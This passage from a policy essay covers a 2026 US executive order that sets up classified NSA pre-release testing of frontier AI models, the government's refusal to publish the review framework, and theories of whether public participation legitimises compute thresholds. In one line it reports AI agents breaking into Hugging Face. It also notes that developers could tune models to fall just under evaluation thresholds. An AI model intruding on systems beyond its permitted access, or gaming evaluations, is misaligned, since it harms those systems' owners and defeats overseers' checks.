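Ten days later, BIS used one of those powers, an export-control power it had never applied to access to an AI model. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, BIS sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within 90 minutes. Export controls, like the 2025 diffusion rule, are exempt from notice and comment. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy also believes that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to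 limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

Critics doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that the companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) more cautiously describes the order as voluntary in form but with significant new review machinery. A company that had just seen the government shut off a competitor's models would have good reason to volunteer. But the order has no penalty for staying out, and no public document ties the directive to the framework.

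If the review really is voluntary, it may miss some models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### Who saw the drafts

The largest companies had a say before Trump signed the order. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft made it voluntary but would have given the government up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued this would slow their releases, and the final order gave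 the government 30 days. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that companies had also argued against mandatory testing, partly because their Chinese rivals faced none. The companies got both changes, though an administration that disliked regulation might have dropped the mandatory version anyway.

The same three companies then commented on a draft of the framework, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August. The same day, the White House announced that it had met its deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents. It presented the final text to companies the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, so even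 they largely depend on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

The administration did not ask for public comment, and probably didn't have to. The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice and comment for binding rules, not for a framework that companies are free to ignore. The legal argument for skipping consultation therefore depends on the review being as voluntary as the order states.

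Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source (the developer does not release the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source later described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

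The closed-source condition does not appear in the order. Under it, if two models had identical cyber skills but only one had published weights, only the closed model would be covered. On security grounds this is backwards, since a developer can restrict a closed model after finding a problem but cannot recall published weights. One practical reason for the condition is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Nolan found disagreement over whom the exclusion helps. It spares companies that publish their models a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

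Companies that submit a model must keep it in a high-security environment during the review, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access, according to Axios. A developer that uses its newest model for its own research could lose much of that use for up to a month.

### The refusal to publish

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged this to Axios on 3 August, but said that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI rules, and the Center for Democracy & Technology led a letter from 28 organizations asking Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the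 left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. In 2024, Americans for Prosperity's sister foundation had asked BIS to withdraw its reporting rule.

The government replied on 30 October by withholding everything it had found, although The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The reply included an index of the documents, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. It lists 30 records totaling 60 pages:

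- The framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order from 24 May, which includes a discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying the trusted partners for a covered model.

The government cited the draft order as its record of the framework's legal basis. The signed order cites no statute as authority for the framework, whereas Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act for its reporting duties, which let critics argue about whether that law authorized them. The government also said that the partner lists came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers picked partners largely from their own customers.

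One of the government's grounds for withholding the framework was Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information. It said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified all or part of the document after August, which US rules allow under strict conditions even when someone has already requested it. The official may also have been speaking imprecisely. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

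The framework was still unpublished in early December, as far as the public record shows. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a separate agreement, announced by the White House on 29 September, in which leading companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and review by a committee of their boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, and it covers the companies that sign it rather than models above a threshold. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reports that a White House task force discussed testing under the June order at a closed meeting in mid-November, and that participation remained voluntary.

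### The case for classified tests

Officials have defended the secrecy mainly in legal terms, but there is a substantive argument for it. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would measure memory instead of skill. A developer that wanted to avoid review could tune its model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services might also learn from the tasks which kinds of attack the US can test for and which of its own systems it worries about. With a list of partners, thieves would know where to look for copies of the model.

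The worry about tuning is weaker than it seems, because a developer that wants to avoid a voluntary review can decline it. Tuning matters only if companies feel unable to refuse, as the critics allege. The other reasons are good, and few of the critics dispute them. Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmarks or the threshold, and the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts. They want to know the rules of the process, such as who decides, on what grounds and for how long.

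Keeping those rules secret also hurts safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published detailed analyses within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that the people now working on safeguards can't know whether the government tests for the same failure or duplicates their work. The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute), a civilian body that tests models, was reportedly told to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the administration about the reported instruction.

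### A public screen with secret tests behind it

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review the strongest models before release. She proposes setting a public threshold, so that developers know whether they face review, and then running classified tests. As a precedent, she cites US export rules for encryption. For decades, the government published the key length above which exporters needed permission but kept its assessment methods secret.

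The history of those rules supports her. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export encryption easily only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer can try them one by one. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of computers to break one in three and a half hours. The published limit gave foreigners a hint about what the NSA could break, but it also let critics demonstrate that the limit was too low to protect anyone. The government raised it and in 2000 largely dropped it. Critics couldn't run a similar demonstration against a secret threshold.

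Unlike a programmer choosing the length of an encryption key, an AI developer finds out how well its model hacks only after training it. De Mooy suggests that officials could publish either the abilities that trigger a review or a compute figure. She also wants developers to be able to predict coverage before a training run ends, but only the compute figure would reliably allow that. She concedes that developers can stay below a compute figure, or greatly improve a model after training with little extra computation. So she would add tests for dangerous abilities, checks on later changes to the model and a power to update the criteria.

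With a screening threshold of 10^26 operations, the NSA would still decide which models were dangerous, but a company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 would know that it had to submit its model for testing. The workload would be manageable at first, but Epoch AI's projections imply that officials would have to raise the threshold or hire many more testers before 2030.

De Mooy's five questions go beyond the threshold. The table sets what she asks for against what the public knew in early December 2026.

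| Question | What De Mooy wants | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The types of ability that count, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides | Press accounts of a three-part definition with undefined terms |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, then release unless officials invoke a specific legal power | "Up to 30 days", with nothing on extensions |
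| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | No criteria; De Mooy put the number of organizations at roughly 100 in August |
| How can a developer object? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | No known procedure, and the order creates no rights that a court could enforce |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of restrictions | No figures |

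The third question has the most obvious risk of favoritism, since early access to a powerful model is worth money. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Department of Defense had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

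### How Congress would define coverage

Members of Congress have proposed bringing back a public compute threshold. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set it at 10^26 operations and require transparency, independent audits and security testing. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, attributes the draft to Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill, so people could dispute the number before any vote. As in 2023, a company could calculate whether the law would cover it, but the threshold would have the same faults as the one it copied.

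Other bills use different triggers. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. An incident trigger doesn't require predicting which models are dangerous, but it applies only after something has gone wrong. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills as of early December 2026.

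Companies have offered their own definitions. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law for the largest developers of frontier models. It suggested thresholds such as around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The spending test would close a gap in California's SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale would escape those duties however large its model, but Anthropic's spending test would cover it. Anthropic would be covered under both SB 53 and its own proposal, so the proposal would not have spared it any compliance costs, but it would have imposed the same costs on well-funded newcomers.

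OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the week that Trump signed the order and the Great American AI Act draft appeared. Khan notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week. Those meetings were private, but Khan could go through the published blueprint provision by provision. Nobody outside the administration and a few companies can do the same with the changes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI requested to the White House framework.

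Trahan has since co-sponsored another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian control. Nolan reports her argument that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But the NSA has expertise in cyberattacks that a civilian agency would struggle to match, and cleared staff who can handle the tests. Moving the decision to a civilian agency would not guarantee openness, since BIS is one and it surveyed AI developers in 2024 without publishing its questions.

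## Does public participation make a threshold legitimate?

Californians could read SB 53, write to the committee that heard it and look up how their senator voted, while nobody outside the government can read the test that decides which models the 2026 federal order covers. Most people would probably call California's procedure fairer. It is less clear that the procedure gave Californians better grounds for accepting the bill's 10^26 threshold, since nobody at the hearing asked where that number came from.

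Political scientists and lawyers were arguing about whether public participation makes rules legitimate long before AI, and they have tested some of their claims on other kinds of rules. In this debate, "legitimate" can mean either that a decision deserves acceptance or that people do accept it. Experiments can measure only whether people accept it.

### The case for leaving it to experts

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone defended public bodies that make rules without answering directly to voters, such as central banks and competition authorities. His main reason, in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), was credibility rather than expertise, because politicians can hire experts too. Elected politicians hold office for a few years and cannot bind their successors, so companies and foreign governments have little reason to trust a policy that takes many years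 to work. A body outside ministers' daily control can make more believable promises.

American experience with thresholds fits this. President Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and BIS could not protect its draft reporting rule from a change of president. An independent commission with its own statute might have preserved the rule. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, by contrast, has survived a parliamentary election and pressure from France and Germany.

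Majone did not think independence was enough, though. He wanted elected officials to give each agency narrow aims, courts to review its decisions, and the law to lay down a public procedure for overruling it. Above all, he wanted agencies to give reasons, because courts and critics can't test a decision without knowing the grounds for it. He also thought that when a rule has serious effects outside the agency's field, as when an environmental measure eliminates jobs, only people who answer to voters should resolve the resulting conflict of values.

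By that standard, legislators should decide how many harmless models the state may burden to catch one additional dangerous model, and experts should translate the answer into FLOP. The AI Act comes fairly close to this division of labor. Parliament and the Council defined the target as models that match the most advanced ones and let the Commission change the figure. But their negotiators also chose the first figure and never explained it, so the EU's threshold meets Majone's requirement of authorization but not his requirement that reasons be given.

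The two executive orders are harder to defend in Majone's terms. Voters elected both presidents, and Biden relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act. But Congress passed that act in 1950 to secure military supplies, and the 2026 order cites no statute for its review framework. BIS and the NSA are not independent of the president, so they can't offer the credibility that Majone thought made up for the loss of direct democratic control.

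### Openness without a vote

Proceduralists put more weight on how officials behave between the first proposal and the final text. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) divide the quality of this process, which they call throughput, into accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. They argue that a good procedure cannot make up for bad results or for citizens who had no say, while a bad procedure can discredit both the results and the vote. Throughput therefore differs from results and participation, which scholars often assume can make up for each other.

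The EU Code of Practice illustrates Schmidt and Wood's point. The 10^25 threshold was never on the agenda, so openness about the drafts could not give participants a say in it. Schmidt and Wood also warn that their four standards can conflict. Including too many participants of one kind, such as businesses, may do harm, and greater transparency may expose how narrow a consultation was. When the Commission publicly announced its separate workshops for model providers, it gave its critics some of their best evidence.

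An argument from output legitimacy requires people to be able to see a procedure's results. Defenders of the classified test might make such an argument, saying that a secret procedure is acceptable if it keeps dangerous models under control. But without even the yearly totals that De Mooy asked for, outsiders cannot judge whether it does.

Even visibly successful participation might not make a threshold legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) is about the power that AI systems exercise, for example by ranking search results, but its argument also applies to the officials who regulate them. Social media companies gave far more people the means to publish and still faced a crisis of trust, because the public questioned their right to set the rules. Abiri concludes that people need to see rules made in institutions they already recognize, hear reasons they can understand, and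 have a real chance to get decisions reconsidered.

A statute passed by a state legislature does well on recognition, but no compute threshold does well on giving reasons that people can follow. A journalist who had the leaked EU draft and the staff of a California committee both mistook the threshold figure for a speed, even though their jobs involved reading the text closely. A developer in the EU can get a second look by arguing that its model is an exception, but a campaign group has no part in that procedure. The 2026 framework has no known appeal for anyone.

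### Who gets heard

Critics of participation reply that procedures open to everyone mostly serve organized groups. There is a good deal of American evidence on this claim, all from fields other than AI.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the final versions of more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of the rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of wealth more directly by matching over 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, to more than 6,000 organizations. Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment and more successful at changing the text.

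Court review may favor groups that can afford to write detailed comments, because an agency must answer those comments for its rule to survive a legal challenge. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms filed the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. The people the rules would protect sent a few general letters.

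A much larger study suggests that most of the advantage comes before the public can comment. Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker, who summarize their work in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, proposed between 1995 and 2024. Firms' stated views agreed with the draft text 64% of the time, compared with 39% for small investors. Among answers to the same question, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the draft.

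That lead shrank to about 1.2 points in the provisions the regulator adopted. In the ones it dropped, small investors were about 7 points more likely than average to have got what they asked for. The researchers think this is because an agency that meets strong opposition finds it legally easier to abandon a provision than to rewrite it. So small investors had influence, but mostly in stopping provisions. Firms met officials in connection with 15% of their answers, compared with about 1% for small investors. As the researchers point out, these figures measure agreement, not cause. A regulator may also side with firms for good reasons.

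The same pattern appears in AI policy. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received briefings on the 2026 order while it was still a draft, and model providers met the chairs of the EU Code before any draft existed. A comment period that opens after officials have a draft comes too late to balance such meetings. The AI Office did better in the summer of 2024 by asking all interested parties for their views before the chairs had written anything.

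Other evidence is more favorable to comment periods. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies replied at length to objections to their legal authority but rarely made changes in response. If BIS had finished its reporting rule, it would probably have accepted METR's correction about "performance" on red-team tests but not the Center for Data Innovation's argument for dropping compute as the basis for the threshold.

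The BIS consultation may not fit this pattern, because companies and trade associations were a minority of its known commenters. Without a final rule, nobody can measure whose comments would have influenced one. The known commenters all had expertise and staff. Ordinary people were missing, as they were from the rules on toxic substances, and simply opening a comment period seems unlikely to bring them in.

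### How procedures look to people outside them

In *Legitimizing Agencies*, Feinstein (2024) used experiments to test whether the way an agency makes a policy affects how legitimate Americans consider it. Over 9,000 people read short accounts of an agency making a policy, on subjects such as payday loans, truckers' working hours and air pollution. Each account stressed a different feature of the process, and readers then rated how legitimate the decision was. Ratings rose modestly but consistently when politically insulated experts had a large role. They may also have risen when the public could take part, though many of those results were too weak to rule out chance. Involving the president had no consistent effect.

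Feinstein and Walters, in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, then tested more kinds of participation. In their first experiment, 4,050 people, split evenly between Trump and Harris voters, read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. The researchers randomly gave each reader one of nine descriptions of how the agency would decide. Readers then answered eight questions on a 1-to-7 scale, including how fair, accountable and trustworthy the agency was.

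| How the agency decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alone | 4.42 |
| Ordinary notice and comment | 4.57 |
| An official "public advocate" commented | 4.75 |
| A panel of ordinary people advised | 4.76 |
| Public advocate, plus notice and comment | 4.78 |
| Panel of ordinary people, plus notice and comment | 4.82 |
| Notice and comment, with outreach to groups likely to stay silent | 4.88 |
| Airlines, pilots' unions, safety advocates and passengers negotiated | 4.88 |
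| The same negotiation, plus notice and comment | 5.05 |

Ordinary notice and comment, the procedure BIS used, had the smallest effect. Its gain over an agency acting alone was about an eighth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) and only marginally significant. Negotiation followed by comment gained about half a standard deviation. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

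In a second experiment, people chose between pairs of procedures that differed in length as well as openness. They accepted delays of years, up to a limit, for the kinds of participation they liked best. This counts against critics such as the law professor Nicholas Bagley, who say that officials have made a fetish of procedure and that the public would rather have quick results. But the right retirement age for a pilot changes little in three years. At the rate MIRI estimated, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of more than 20 in that time, and people who knew this might accept less delay in setting a compute threshold.

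These numbers are not forecasts for compute thresholds. Neither set of experiments concerned AI, the online volunteers in the pilot study were better educated than the population, and the researchers told them exactly what the procedure was. Few people learn how a real rule was made. BIS's proposal attracted little press, so its comment period can hardly have changed how most Americans saw the rule. Participation may still improve a rule that the public hasn't heard of, but it won't make the public accept it.

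Feinstein and Walters also review earlier work by Jed Stiglitz that bears on Majone's emphasis on reasons. Stiglitz found that people with no stake in a decision were more satisfied with it, and thought it fairer, when the official gave reasons, particularly if a court could review them. A short explanation of 10^26 would have been the easiest improvement for the White House or BIS to make, since it takes only a few pages.

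### Citizens chosen by lot

Deliberative democrats think regulators consult the wrong people when they rely on comment periods. They would choose a group of citizens by lot to resemble the population, give it time and expert briefings, and let it reach a recommendation. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue for using such panels in decisions about AI. They define a democratic process as one in which participants have a kind of equality at some essential stage. A comment period does not meet that definition, since officials may weigh letters as they like and a trade association's lawyers will usually write a better letter than a nurse.

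Their paper sets out six levels of power that an authority can hand over. At level 0 the authority decides alone. At level 1 citizens inform its decision, and at level 2 they write a full decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 citizens' decisions are binding. At level 4 a new process starts automatically when some condition is met, and at level 5 citizens also control when and how these processes run. Both US executive orders belong at level 0. BIS's comment period and the drafting of the EU Code come closest to level 1, although neither gave participants equal standing. The scale suits presidents and agencies better than legislatures, whose members are already elected.

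None of the governments that adopted a threshold appears to have put it to a citizens' panel. AI companies have used similar methods, but on other subjects. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for how a model should behave. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and used one of the clauses to train a model that it released. The project counts as level 1 because the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

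A public panel could usefully discuss a threshold like 10^25 FLOP even though it could not work out what a model trained with that much compute can do. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25, two of which it put above 10^26, so choosing the lower figure meant assessing 31 more models. If each assessment costs $1 million, which is within the range that METR's witness gave California legislators, the extra cost is $31 million. Suppose experts think there is a one in ten chance that one of the 31 is dangerous and that an assessment would reveal it. The cost is then about $310 million for each dangerous model the state can expect to catch. People who have never heard of a FLOP can discuss whether that is worth paying and who should pay it. The one in ten figure is hypothetical, and experts would disagree about the real number, so the panel would need to hear from several of them.

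At level 2, a panel might recommend that the rules cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues suggested, and leave specialists to convert that into FLOP. An authority that rejected the recommendation would have to explain why. A binding panel would require a change in EU law because the AI Act gives the decision to the Commission, but an advisory panel would not.

There are practical objections to panels, some backed by evidence. Whoever writes the question shapes the answer. A panel asked to choose between 10^25 and 10^26, for example, has no chance to say that compute is the wrong measure. Ovadya and colleagues themselves warn against binding an authority to a process whose members are poorly informed, unrepresentative or open to manipulation. Feinstein and Walters cite research finding that people in three US states largely distrusted such panels. They also cite European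 studies in which a government lost legitimacy by departing from a panel's advice, though giving reasons repaired some of the damage. In their own experiment, readers rated negotiation among interested groups above a panel of ordinary people, even when a comment period followed both. An advisory panel on the EU threshold could therefore leave the Commission worse off than no panel, unless the Commission was ready to follow its advice or explain why it did not.

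### Five tests

These theories differ on who should decide, but they all depend on some of the same facts. The table applies five tests to the thresholds discussed here. It includes BIS's proposal, which never took effect, because it is the only federal one that went through notice and comment.

| Rule | Published before it was fixed? | Who could respond? | Reasons for the figure? | Did anything change? | Who can revise it? |
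|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (10^26) | No | Nobody, formally | None | No | Commerce Department, until a new president revoked the order |
| BIS proposal, 2024 (10^26) | Yes | Anyone, for 30 days | None | No, and BIS never replied | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act (10^25) | No, apart from a leak two days before the deal | Governments, negotiators and those with access to them | A general aim, but nothing on the tenfold cut | Yes, in private | Commission, subject to a veto |
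| EU guidelines, 2025 (10^23) | Yes, as 10^22 | Anyone with relevant expertise, for 30 days | Yes, briefly | Yes, tenfold, with no respondent credited | Commission, with no veto |
| California SB 53 (10^26 and $500 million) | Yes, the revenue test for under a week before the committee vote | Anyone in writing, a few witnesses in person | Consistency with the earlier bill; sparing start-ups | The revenue test, audits and penalties, but not 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice |
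| New York RAISE Act, as amended (10^26 and $500 million) | 10^26 yes; leaders settled the revenue test before the amending bill appeared | Legislators and people who contacted them | None known for 10^26 | The cost test gave way to a revenue test | Legislature |
| US order, 2026 (classified cyber test) | No, and still secret | A few companies, on the order and framework | None public | Review became voluntary and shorter | NSA director, with no published procedure |

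The guidelines were made more openly than the law they interpret, but the duties attached to 10^23 are much lighter than those attached to 10^25. The EU public was formally consulted on the lighter obligation. Majone would consider this backwards, because heavier duties involve larger conflicts of value.

A change to a draft after public comment is also weaker evidence that officials considered the comments than it seems. They may change a draft for reasons unrelated to the comments, or keep it unchanged after reading every letter carefully. Only a published explanation would show whether they considered the comments. California's working group published one, but it did not recommend a threshold figure.

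### A bad start that is easy to correct

Officials might choose a threshold hastily and in private, under a law that lets them replace it within months. Both major thresholds were introduced as provisional: the 2023 order presented 10^26 as an interim figure, and the preamble to the AI Act calls 10^25 an initial one. There is a reasonable argument for starting this way. Any first number in a fast-moving field will soon be wrong, and a published number, even a poor one, gives critics something to challenge, as the 40-bit limit on encryption did.

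A promise to revise a threshold means little if nobody is likely to keep it. Neither the Commerce Department nor the Commission ever changed its threshold. Only insiders could start a revision in either case, and a campaigner who thinks the EU threshold is too high has no formal way to make the Commission reconsider it.

Making revision even easier would not solve this, and it has a drawback. Majone argued that overruling an agency should be neither too easy nor too difficult, because people cannot rely on decisions that are too easily overruled, and decisions that are too hard to overrule lose their democratic basis. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so they also have an interest in a threshold that does not change overnight. Majone thought German merger law struck a good balance. The economics minister may allow a merger that the competition authority has blocked, but must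 first obtain the opinion of another independent body and publicly take the political blame. Ministers rarely use this power. A similar rule for thresholds would let the Commission change the figure at any time, provided it first published the scientific panel's advice and its own reasons.

Legislators could also make a threshold expire after, say, two years unless officials readopted it and gave reasons. Defenders of the threshold would then have to act to keep it, but opponents of any regulation could win by waiting, without having to argue. BIS's reporting rule ended that way after a change of president, with no statement on its merits. SB 53's yearly review is milder, since the Legislature may ignore the advice.

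If officials can revise a threshold but never discuss doing so, their power to revise it does not make up for the way they adopted it. The threshold would gain some legitimacy if they reopened the question in public, even if they kept the number, as long as they explained why. The explanation would supply the reasons missing at the start, though three years late in the case of 10^25.

### People with no vote at all

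Suppose someone uses an American model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations to carry out a cyberattack on a hospital in Nairobi. The model falls below California's and New York's thresholds, so only the EU's lower threshold would require its developer to test it and guard it against theft. The AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks to the Union, so it would protect the hospital only if safeguards against those risks happened to prevent the attack too. People in Kenya had no vote on any of these thresholds, whereas an Ohio resident affected by California's law can at least vote in elections for Congress, which could override it.

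If a developer tests a model and protects its weights to satisfy the EU, users outside the EU also benefit and pay little for it, so they have a weak complaint about not having been consulted. The complaint is much stronger when a threshold takes something away, as the diffusion rule of January 2025 did to most of the world's countries. Their governments had no vote in the Congress that had given BIS the power to do this.

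Theories built around a state don't settle what these people are owed. Majone thought that delicate judgments about balancing efficiency and fairness can be legitimate only within a fairly homogeneous political community, and he doubted that even the EU was one. His view is a reason against a single world threshold decided by majority. So is Abiri's condition that people should see rules made in institutions they recognize as their own, because no global body has that standing for AI. Treaties would let each government consent for its own people, but the limits in the proposals so far differ by a factor of a thousand.

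Ovadya and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that a panel chosen by lot can draw members from any set of countries, including those without reliable voter rolls, and can work alongside existing governments. A global panel could say how much risk people outside the US and EU are willing to accept from models trained inside them, but it could not make the US government or the EU act on its answer.

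More modest forms of access already exist. The Administrative Procedure Act lets "interested persons" comment, whether or not they are citizens, and the EU's survey on its guidelines required only relevant expertise. A Kenyan engineer could therefore have written to BIS or the Commission. Few Kenyan engineers are likely to have known this, and officials could have ignored their letters without electoral consequences.

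Published reasons would help people in this position more than a right to comment would. Governments copy one another's thresholds. A legislator in Nairobi or Brasília who is considering a 10^26 threshold would want to know what it was meant to catch, how many harmless models the officials who first adopted it were willing to burden, and whether they still think it is right. Those officials have not publicly answered any of these questions.
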